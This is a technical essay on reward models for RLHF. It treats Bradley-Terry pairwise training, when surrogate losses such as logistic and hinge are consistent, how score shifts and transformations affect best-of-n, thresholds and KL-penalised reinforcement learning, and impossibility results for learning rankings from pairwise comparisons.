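# Surrogate loss consistency and reward models: when pairwise training suits selection, thresholds and reinforcement learning

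## How reward models are trained and how their scores are used

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the score. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare a limited number of responses, developers train the reward model on those choices, and it can then score any number of new responses without further human comparisons. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model towards responses people prefer.

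A reward model is trained by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit human choices. Ideally, training would minimise the target loss, which might be 1 whenever the model puts a pair of responses in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. But because this loss jumps between two values, its gradient does not show how to adjust the model. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth substitute, the surrogate loss, and a branch of statistics studies when success on the surrogate carries over to the target. There is a further gap between this target and how reward models are used, because ordering pairs is rarely the purpose. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses, to accept or reject responses by a cut-off, or to train a policy, which is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

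### Preference data

Reward models are trained on comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and its response is labeled as better. The survey also gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

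In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. The labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the label on a pair often depends on who supplied it.

Datasets have grown since then. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators verified a small part of that collection, and language models did most of the remaining labelling and filtering, using the verified examples as a guide.

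### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how the labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rate sports teams from match results. Every response has a positive strength, and a judge picks y over y' with a probability equal to y's share of the two strengths added together. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the modern form by writing each strength as e raised to the score:

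P(y beats y') = e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y')) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, 2 points gives 88%, and 4.6 points gives 99%.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of conditions that produces this formula. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution would give the Thurstone model instead.) These are strong conditions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local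 approximation whose main attraction is its simple loss.

One of its predictions, that labels for close pairs should be nearly random, does match what Meta observed. Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen response was. On safety comparisons, the safety reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with 94.3% of the labels where annotators had called one response significantly better. It agreed with only 55.3% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, close to the 50% expected by chance.

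Reward modelling also applies the Bradley-Terry model outside its original setting. Sun and his co-authors contrast it with a public chatbot ranking that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A preference dataset typically compares a given response only once. That is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the reward model has to predict each score, even on its training prompts, from what it has learned about features the response shares with other texts.

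### The loss on one pair

In the standard design, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out, a transformer language model reads the prompt and the response, and its output at the final token serves as the score. Training then looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. If the annotator chose y_w (the winner) over y_l (the loser), the loss on that pair is

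−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose the reward model scores the winner 1.5 and the loser 0.3. The gap Δ is 1.2, so the model gives the observed label a probability of σ(1.2) = 0.77, and the loss, using the natural logarithm, is −log 0.77 = 0.26. If the annotator had chosen the other response, Δ would be −1.2 and the loss would be 1.46. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever response the annotator chose.

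If training then widens the gap from 1.2 to 3, the logistic loss falls from 0.26 to 0.05, although the order was already right and the target loss stays at 0. So the logistic loss depends on the size of the gap as well as the order. The gap represents the log odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other. Disagreement among labellers keeps gaps from growing without limit, since a wide gap adds a large loss for every label that goes the other way. Statisticians use a calibration function to work out how small the logistic loss must be before the order is reliable. The function relates how far the logistic loss is above its minimum to how far the target loss is above its own.

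Developers sometimes modify the loss. Meta subtracted a margin from Δ, with a larger margin for pairs that annotators had rated as further apart. This improved the accuracy of its helpfulness model, especially on clearly different responses, but a gap between two scores no longer translates directly into log odds. The plain Bradley-Terry loss remains competitive; the eight Skywork reward models, which use only that loss, led seven benchmarks when they appeared in 2025. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of the judgement, because a score alone doesn't explain the judgement.

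### Three uses of a score

Best-of-n draws n responses to a prompt from a reference policy, π_ref, and returns the one with the highest score. It leaves the language model unchanged. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse it as a method used at inference time, when a person is waiting for an answer. Selection can also be used in training. Meta drew several responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned its model on the selected responses, a method it called rejection sampling.

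A threshold rule accepts a response when r(x, y) is at least some threshold t. Data filtering, which *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists among the uses of reward models, can work this way. The method in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws responses in small batches and stops as soon as one meets the threshold. Meta classified a response as unsafe when its safety score, which ran from 0 to 1, was below 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses this rule flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Meta trained the score with an auxiliary safety loss as well as the pairwise loss, so these results are not clean evidence of how well a score trained only on comparisons would work.

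Reinforcement learning changes the language model. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the current policy π, looks up their scores and makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref seldom produces. A policy that always gave one particular response, to which π_ref assigns a probability of one in eight, would have a divergence of log 8, or about 2.1.

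The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the score for each unit of divergence. Meta standardised the scores, then used β = 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. If one standard deviation of the score counts as 1 point, then at β = 0.01 a 1-point gain offsets an increase in divergence of 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the main reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy's responses close to these.

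### What each use needs from the score

Each training pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and most are typical responses from some language model. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the quality of a reward model by its pairwise error, the probability that the reward model and the true reward order two responses from π_ref differently, counting half an error when only one of them has a tie. Pairwise error doesn't capture everything that matters when the scores are used. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response, so a single poor response with an inflated score can decide the result. A threshold compares scores with a fixed number that appears in no training pair, and it applies that number to responses to unrelated prompts. Reinforcement learning trades score against divergence, so the size of score differences matters as well as their direction. When does a small pairwise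 loss guarantee good decisions in each of these uses?

One way to distinguish the uses of a reward model is to change its scores without changing the order of the responses to any prompt, then check which decisions change. The table covers three such changes: adding an amount c(x) that may differ between prompts, multiplying by a positive constant k, and applying a strictly increasing function g that is the same for all prompts.

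| Use | Shift by c(x) | Multiply by k > 0 | Apply an increasing function g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same choice: all n candidates answer one prompt and move together. | Same choice: the highest score stays highest. | Same choice: g preserves order. |
| Threshold at t | Fails: the bar rises for some prompts and drops for others, and no single new cut-off repairs this. | Works again with the cut-off at k·t. | Works again with the cut-off at g(t). |
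| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Same policy: for a given prompt, every policy's average score moves by c(x). | Different policy: the effect is that of dividing β by k. | Different policy in general: g stretches some gaps and shrinks others. |

The shift is the most troublesome of the three for anyone who wants a threshold, because it leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 2.0 and 0.5, and two responses to another prompt 1.0 and −1.0. With a cut-off of 0, three responses pass. Subtracting 3 from both scores on the first prompt keeps their gap at 1.5 and the loss on that pair at 0.20, but both responses now fail, including the one that had the highest score of the four. A cut-off low enough to readmit both would also admit the −1.0 response that the original cut-off rejected.

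OpenAI's InstructGPT team noticed that the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward" and added a bias to the reward model so that responses written by the labellers scored 0 on average. This bias sets one constant for the whole model, but the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A trained network's zero point probably does not vary at random between prompts, since the same weights score every prompt, but nothing in the pairwise loss constrains it.

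One option is to replace the score with a rank. *InfAlign* (2024) ranks each response among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, and none of the three changes affects this rank. Because the rank is relative, a response to a hard prompt can outrank nearly all of the reference policy's responses and still be bad.

Multiplying the scores by a constant or transforming them nonlinearly does change the logistic loss. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are plentiful, training therefore determines both the scale and the shape of the scores. For example, Sun et al. prove that, under regularity conditions, the learned reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. Pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled test pairs that the model orders correctly, doesn't determine scale or shape, so two reward models can have identical accuracy on every test set and still produce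 different policies when used for training.

An increasing transformation of reward scores preserves the order of responses but can change how strongly reinforcement learning favors the better one. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two good responses, one that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and a penalty strength of 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the better response against the other by about 10. When the scores are transformed into the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference answer, the factor is 1.01.

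Applying an increasing transformation to a reward doesn't change which response scores highest, so it doesn't affect best-of-n or any other procedure that simply looks for the highest score. It can affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where a change in the spacing of the scores changes how far the policy moves and towards which responses. In arguing that the Bradley-Terry model is unnecessary, Sun and colleagues claim that a reward model need only match the true reward up to an increasing transformation, which is wrong for this kind of reinforcement learning.

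## What consistency guarantees for a single comparison

The simplest test of a pairwise loss is one pair of responses, y and y', to one prompt x. If a developer asked many labellers, some share η would prefer y and the rest would prefer y'. A positive score gap d = r(x, y) − r(x, y') predicts the label y, and a negative gap predicts y'. The names y and y' don't depend on which response wins, so d can have either sign. Predicting one of two labels is binary classification, and statisticians worked out much of its theory in the 2000s. Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, explains that the theory applies to scores because a scoring function's regret at ordering pairs equals the regret of a classifier that uses only the sign of the gap. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, treat reward model training the same way.

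### Excess risk

Risk is the expected value of a loss. Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer y to y', so η = 0.7. A reward model that puts y ahead will disagree with the label 30% of the time, and one that puts y' ahead will disagree 70% of the time. No reward model can get below 30%, so a mistake is fairly measured by its excess risk, the amount above that minimum, which is 0.4 here. In general, a wrong order has an excess risk of θ = |2η − 1|, which also measures how clear the preference is, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

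The misranking regret is the average excess over all pairs. A regret of 0.2 means the model's expected pairwise accuracy is 20 percentage points below the best any model could reach on those labels.

For the logistic loss, the risk on the same pair is

C(d) = η log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^d)

with natural logarithms throughout. It is lowest when d = log(η/(1 − η)), the log odds that a labeller prefers y. The minimum is −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), the entropy of the label. At η = 0.7 the best gap is 0.85 and the lowest attainable risk is 0.611. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, shows that the excess above this minimum is the KL divergence between the true preference probability η and the model's estimate, σ(d). The average of this excess over all pairs is the logistic regret.

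The minimum loss can be large. Two labellers who choose independently agree on a pair with probability (1 + θ²)/2. If every pair were equally clear, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply a θ of 0.67, and the best possible reward model would still have an average loss of about 0.45. A measured loss of 0.47 would then be only 0.02 above the minimum. Every guarantee below depends on this difference, which developers usually can't calculate because they can measure the loss but don't know the minimum.

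### When a surrogate is consistent

A reward model can have a lower logistic loss than another and still order the pair wrongly. With η still at 0.7, a model with a gap of 2 orders the pair correctly but is overconfident, and its risk is 0.727. A model with a gap of −0.01 has a lower risk, 0.695, even though it orders the pair wrongly.

The order must be right once the risk is close enough to its minimum. If y is not ahead, the lowest possible risk is that of a tie, log 2 ≈ 0.693, which is 0.082 above the minimum. So any gap with excess risk below 0.082 has the right sign.

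More generally, a surrogate is consistent if driving its excess risk to zero also drives the target's excess risk to zero, whatever the distribution of pairs and labels. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) prove in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that a surrogate is consistent exactly when, for every η other than ½, forcing the gap to be zero or to have the wrong sign raises the lowest attainable surrogate risk. A convex loss meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at a gap of zero and slopes downwards there. The logistic loss does, with a slope of −½. This test works because the slope of the risk at a gap of zero is 2η − 1 times the slope of the loss, so the risk falls in the direction of the preferred response.

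Convexity alone doesn't guarantee consistency. Bartlett and his co-authors give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2z) for negative z and e^(−z) for positive z, where z is the winner's lead. This loss is convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero, so for any η between one third and two thirds the risk is lowest at an exact tie. A reward model could minimise the loss perfectly and still give equal scores to both responses in every 60/40 pair.

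### The calibration function of the logistic loss

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, but training stops before then. Rates come from the calibration function, which gives the smallest excess surrogate risk compatible with each level of excess target risk. Steinwart developed the general theory for any target loss and any surrogate in 2007, and the chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions* in his 2008 textbook with Christmann gives a full account. In the binary case, Bartlett and his co-authors write the function as ψ(θ).

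Its value for the logistic loss follows from the risk above. The risk is convex in d and has its minimum on the correct side of zero, so it rises all the way from that minimum to zero and beyond. The cheapest mistake is therefore a tie, or a gap only just on the wrong side. Its excess risk is log 2 minus the entropy of the label. Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives

ψ(θ) = log 2 + ((1 + θ)/2) log((1 + θ)/2) + ((1 − θ)/2) log((1 − θ)/2)

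Each logarithm on the right contains a −log 2, and since the two weights add up to 1, these cancel the log 2 in front. What remains is

ψ(θ) = ½(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) log(1 − θ)

At θ = 0.4 this is 0.082, the figure found above for η = 0.7. At θ = 1, where labellers are unanimous, it is log 2.

The simpler lower bound ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2 is often more convenient. Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at θ = 0, and its second derivative, 1/(1 − θ²), is at least 1, so integrating twice gives the bound.

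The next step is to average over pairs. A misordered pair with clarity θ contributes at least ψ(θ) to the logistic regret, and a correctly ordered pair contributes at least zero. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the average of these contributions is at least ψ of the average mistake (this is Jensen's inequality). The result is the comparison inequality:

ψ(misranking regret) ≤ logistic regret

Combined with the lower bound, it becomes

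misranking regret ≤ √(2 × logistic regret)

Zhang had already proved this square-root bound, and Bartlett and colleagues showed that the version with ψ is the best possible if nothing more is known about the labels. Suppose the logistic regret is 0.02 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms). The misranking regret is then at most 0.2, and it can be that high. If every pair splits 60/40 and the reward model puts every gap barely on the wrong side of zero, the logistic regret is 0.0201 and the misranking regret is 0.2. Because of the square root, halving the bound on misranking regret requires a fourfold reduction in the logistic regret.

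Both regrets are averages over the whole distribution of pairs, which the training set only samples. A large network can memorise its training labels, including those that differ from the majority preference by chance, and so reach a training loss well below the minimum attainable on new pairs. A low training loss is therefore little evidence that the network orders new pairs correctly. The comparison inequality can be used to bound ordering errors only once there is a bound on the expected loss, from a held-out test set or a separate statistical argument.

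### Regret and disagreement with the true order

Misranking regret weights each mistake by θ, so getting a 51/49 pair wrong adds one-fiftieth as much as getting a unanimous pair wrong. The probability of disagreeing with the true order counts every mistake equally. Regret can never exceed this probability and can be much smaller. In the 60/40 example, the regret is 0.2 even though the reward model puts every pair in the wrong order.

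For a less extreme example, suppose η is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across pairs. The lowest attainable logistic loss is then 0.50, and a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. A reward model with a loss of 0.52 has closed about 90% of that gap. It could still misorder 49% of pairs if it fit the clearer pairs perfectly and gave the closest ones nearly tied scores in the wrong order. Its pairwise accuracy would be 63%, compared with an attainable 75%, so its misranking regret would be 0.12.

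This matters for best-of-n because the pairwise error in Sriraman and Block's analysis counts disagreements with the true order without weighting them. A small logistic regret still limits these disagreements on clear pairs. If the logistic regret is ε, the share of all pairs that have clarity of at least θ and are in the wrong order is at most ε/ψ(θ), since each such pair contributes at least ψ(θ) to the regret. The third column of the table gives this limit for ε = 0.02.

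| Labellers split at least | θ | Largest share of pairs this clear and misordered | Largest regret if every pair is this clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.2 | 99% | 0.20 |
| 75/25 | 0.5 | 15% | 0.08 |
| 90/10 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 100/0 | 1.0 | 3% | 0.03 |

If the logistic regret goes to zero, so does the limit in every row. Disagreement therefore goes to zero for any fixed distribution of pairs without exact ties in preference. The rate depends on how many pairs are close to tied, and no single rate holds for all distributions.

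### Why clear preferences help

The last column of the table comes from a stronger inequality. The ratio ψ(θ)/θ grows with θ, so clear pairs contribute more logistic regret per unit of misranking regret than close ones do. If θ is never below 0.5, meaning that at least 75% of labellers agree on every pair, then every mistake satisfies θ ≤ (0.5/ψ(0.5)) ψ(θ). Since ψ(0.5) is 0.131, the factor is about 3.8, and averaging gives

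misranking regret ≤ 3.8 × logistic regret

Under the linear bound, a logistic regret of 0.02 guarantees a misranking regret below 0.08, compared with 0.2 under the general bound. The linear bound's relative advantage grows as training reduces the logistic regret. At a logistic regret of 0.0002, the general bound is 0.02 and the linear bound is about 0.0008.

Real preference data probably don't meet this condition, because labels on close pairs can be nearly random, as in Meta's safety comparisons. Bartlett and his co-authors use a weaker condition that may be more realistic. They assume only that close pairs are rare, so that the share of pairs with η within t of ½ shrinks at least as fast as t^β. For the logistic loss, their theorem bounds the misranking regret by a constant times the logistic regret raised to the power (1 + β)/(2 + β). With no condition (β = 0), the power is ½, as before.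 When η is spread evenly, β is 1 and the power is ⅔. The power approaches 1, the linear case, as β grows. Training doesn't need to change or use the value of β, because only the analysis uses the condition.

Developers can also make preferences clearer by collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority vote. If 60% of labellers prefer y, a majority of five will prefer it 68% of the time. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2026) shows that this aggregation can give a comparison inequality that is linear, the strongest possible form, over some range. But the extra labels cost money, and the learned gap represents the log odds of a majority vote, so a developer who wants individual labellers' preferences has to convert it back.

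### Other losses

The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has a linear bound that requires no condition on the labels. The table compares four losses as functions of the winner's lead z. Their scales differ, so the last column sets each loss's excess risk to 2% of its value at a tie.

| Loss | Formula | Best gap at preference η | ψ(θ) | Largest misranking regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | ½(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) log(1 − θ) | 0.17 |
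| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 2η − 1 | θ² | 0.14 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | θ | 0.02 |

The hinge loss looks far better than the rest on this measure, but a small hinge excess is harder to reach. The gap that minimizes the hinge loss jumps from −1 to 1 as η passes ½, so the model has to reproduce a step function. With η = 0.7, a gap of 0.2 has the right sign, but its hinge excess is 0.32, compared with 0.4 for a tie.

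The hinge loss also discards how strongly one response is preferred. The score gap that minimizes the expected hinge loss is 1 for both a 60/40 pair and a 95/5 pair, and Zhang concludes that hinge scores carry no reliable information about probabilities. With the other three losses, the preference probability can be recovered from the gap. Losing this information matters little for best-of-n but a good deal for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

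The logistic and exponential losses have nearly the same bounds but treat large gaps differently. If a reward model scores one response 5 points higher and the labeller picks the other, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss is about 148. A few careless labels could therefore dominate training with the exponential loss, and Zhang's analysis also supports using the logistic loss when gaps are large. The squared loss penalises a lead of 3 for the preferred response as much as a deficit of 1. Zhang recommends setting the loss to zero for leads above 1, which removes the penalty on large correct leads and leaves ψ unchanged.

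The logistic loss is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants one score to serve several purposes. Its guarantee for ordering is weaker than the hinge loss's, but the differences between scores estimate log odds.

### Two assumptions that reward modelling breaks

The derivation optimized the gap for each pair separately. A reward model cannot do this because it assigns one score to each response, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log odds add up in the same way, and a reward model can match the best gap for every pair. Real preferences need not satisfy this constraint. For one natural method of ranking three or more items from comparisons, Cheng and Duchi prove that no convex surrogate fitted to single comparisons is consistent.

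The theory also assumes that the model class contains every measurable function, so that training can reach the lowest possible risk. Without this assumption, training can get the order wrong, as an example adapted from Zhang shows. Suppose 99.9% of labellers prefer y, but the model class can estimate that share only as 100% or 10%. The first estimate is almost exactly right, but a single contrary label makes its logistic loss infinite, so with enough data training selects the second and ranks y below the alternative. Neural networks are far more flexible, but they are still a restricted class, and Mohri and Zhong prove that comparison bounds can become uninformative for classes that can separate some pairs only by tiny gaps.

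## From comparisons to one score per response

A reward model gives each response one score, so the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Three responses form three pairs, but the model can set only two of the gaps freely. With nine responses, there are 36 pairs and only eight free gaps. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, describes this small number of free gaps as both the model's appeal and its limit. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

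When preferences don't follow this pattern, training has to fit some pairs less well in order to fit others better, even if the data are unlimited and the network can give any response any score. So it matters which pairs the logistic loss fits less well.

### The fit follows average win rates

Fix a prompt and write p(y, z) for the probability that a labeller prefers y to z. Suppose that both responses in each training pair are independent draws from π_ref, and that scores are unrestricted. For one pair with gap d, the slope of the expected logistic loss is σ(d) − p, the fitted probability minus the true one. Raising r(y) changes the gap between y and every other response at once, so at the minimum these errors must average to zero:

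Σ_z π_ref(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z π_ref(z) p(y, z)

The right-hand side is W(y), the win rate of y against the reference policy. The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts. Both sides count a comparison between two identical responses as half a win. The model may be wrong about individual pairs, but its average prediction for each response exactly matches W(y).

Let G(s) = Σ_z π_ref(z) σ(s − r(z)) be the predicted win rate of a response with score s. G is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response. Since G(r(y)) = W(y), one response scores higher than another exactly when its win rate is higher.

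Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for pairs drawn uniformly. The win rate is then the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average success against all the others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to any sampling distribution. The argument holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, but it requires the loss to reach its minimum at finite scores, which doesn't happen if, say, one response wins every comparison. Siththaranjan et al. add a small penalty on large scores to handle such cases.

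This is good news for anyone who uses a reward model to select responses. If the goal is to beat the reference policy as often as possible, the highest-scoring response is the right choice even when the Bradley-Terry model is badly wrong. (How much best-of-n loses when the scores are only approximately right is a separate matter.)

The squared loss from the previous section has the same property in a simpler form, because its minimiser is r(y) = 2W(y) − 1 plus a constant. But the link between score gaps and probabilities has to be strictly increasing. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a curve learned from the data. This curve can have flat stretches, so two responses with different scores can have the same predicted win rate. The paper recommends ranking by the predicted win rates instead of the scores.

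### When the majority order differs

Suppose 50% of labellers rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, while 5% rank them A, C, B and 45% rank them B, C, A. Each labeller is consistent. A developer who samples pairs uniformly sees A preferred to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives scores of 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C.

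| Pair | Share preferring the first | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, so the majority order is A, B, C, but the fit puts B first. B's average win rate against the three responses is (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.95)/3 = 0.63, compared with 0.53 for A and 0.33 for C. A scores lower than B because 55% of labellers rank A first and 45% rank it last, whereas hardly anyone ranks B last.

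Each fitted probability is off by 0.16, and more data will not reduce these errors. The fitted order agrees with 65% of labels, modestly below the majority order's 68.3%. A developer who cares about pairwise accuracy would still call this a failure of consistency, because minimizing the logistic loss has not maximized it. But a developer who wants to beat a randomly drawn response would be satisfied.

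The hinge loss, which had the best guarantee for a single pair, also fails to recover the majority order. Its minimiser scores A and B equally and C one point lower.

The conflict disappears under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as the larger of those two. In the example, that majority would have to be at least 0.95, but it is 0.55. The condition is weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, in which the first two probabilities determine the third.

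To see why it works, suppose a majority prefers y to z. Strong stochastic transitivity then implies that y does at least as well as z against every third response w. If z beats w, y must beat w by at least as much. If w beats both, majorities prefer w to y and y to z, so w must beat z by at least as much as it beats y. If y beats w but z doesn't, the claim already holds. Averaging over opponents therefore gives y the higher win rate, whatever the sampling probabilities. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, A ranks first once its share against C exceeds 0.85.

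### Impossibility results for rankings

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, study the pairwise target directly. In their setting, which they motivate with web search, each judgement is a set of weighted preferences among the results for one query, and the loss is the total weight of the preferences that the scores violate. They prove that finding scores with the lowest expected loss is NP-hard. Minimising a consistent surrogate would solve this problem, so no consistent surrogate can be minimised efficiently unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. This rules out convex surrogates, which can generally be minimised efficiently.

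The hardness comes from cycles. When majority preferences form cycles, any ranking has to violate some of them, and finding the ranking with the smallest total penalty for violations gets hard as the number of items grows. With three responses, a computer can check all six orders. But even with few responses, no convex loss that assigns one score per item is consistent for this target if the ranking comes from sorting the scores. Calauzènes and colleagues showed this in 2012 without any assumption about P and NP. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) strengthens the result by showing that, for r items, a consistent convex surrogate needs at least r(r − 1)/2 − 2 output numbers, or 34 for nine responses, however they are turned into a ranking.

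More surprisingly, Duchi and his co-authors find that pairwise training can fail even when the right order is obvious. They call a population low-noise if the net preference for i over k is always at least the sum of the net preferences along any chain from i to k, which rules out cycles. They prove that even for low-noise populations, no convex loss on score gaps is consistent when applied to individual judgements. This also holds for losses that subtract a margin based on the strength of the preference, as Meta did for Llama 2.

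This is compatible with the win-rate argument, even though low noise looks like a strong form of transitivity, because low noise also depends on how often each pair is compared. A net preference in their setting is the margin of preference multiplied by that frequency. If every pair is equally common, low noise implies strong stochastic transitivity and the logistic loss recovers the right order. Otherwise, both can fail. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C, and that A and C are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs. The net preferences are 0.1 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 2 for A over C, which satisfies the low-noise condition. The logistic fit gives B a score of 1.10, A 0.49 and C 0. The many comparisons of A with C hold their scores close together, while B's few comparisons with C push B far above both.

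Cheng and Duchi rule out every convex surrogate fitted to single comparisons for a different ranking. For each response, they split one point among the responses that beat it, in proportion to its losses to each, and then rank responses by the total points they receive. Beating a response that rarely loses therefore earns more. With uniform sampling, A gets 1.28 points, B 1.13 and C 0.58. A comes first because most of B's few losses are to A. Training with the logistic loss on the same comparisons puts B first.

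Intuitively, their result holds because a surrogate's expected loss is a plain weighted average over comparisons, while their rule divides by each response's total losses. A single comparison contains no information about that total.

These theorems show that pairwise training can't recover the best order under every reasonable definition of "best". It can still produce a meaningful order. For example, the logistic and squared losses are both consistent for ranking by win rate under uniform sampling.

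### Aggregating labels before training

Combining comparisons before computing the loss avoids both negative results. Cheng and Duchi collect at least k comparisons among the k responses to a prompt, compute the points from that batch, and fit the scores to them with a squared loss. They discard any batch in which some response never loses, because that response's points can't be divided. This procedure is consistent for their ranking.

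Duchi, Mackey and Jordan first average all the judgements for a query. They then keep only the net preference for each pair and use it as the weight on a convex loss. For A, B and C, the weights would be 0.1 on A over B, 0.1 on A over C and 0.9 on B over C, and zero in the reverse directions. They prove that this method is consistent whenever the average preferences contain no cycles, even without the low-noise condition. The original loss failed because it penalized both directions of the same pair, so the minority's votes also affected the scores.

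Removing the minority's votes means that the logistic loss approaches its minimum only as the three gaps go to infinity. The order is right, but the gaps no longer estimate log odds, and neither do those from the hinge loss.

The larger obstacle is that both procedures need many comparisons among the same few responses, which typical preference datasets lack. A developer could collect a full set of comparisons for each prompt, but a fixed budget would then cover fewer prompts.

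### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a developer's choice of which pairs to compare doesn't affect the reward model's scores given unlimited data, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the responses. If the model doesn't hold, the scores depend partly on that choice.

Even with independent draws, the sampling distribution determines the weights in the average win rate. In the A, B, C example, B's win rate exceeds A's by 0.45c − 0.05, where c is the share of responses that are C. The fit therefore ranks B first if c is above one ninth and A first if it is below. Making C, a weak response, rarer can change the winner from B to A even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

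Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly. Raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the data reverses the order of the other two. They also used a Pew Research Center survey question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the alternatives were sampled uniformly, "not too likely" had the highest win rate. Moving 20% of the sampling probability was enough to change the top answer. The survey options stand in for responses here, so the result shows that the effect occurs with real disagreement, but not how common it is in reward-model data.

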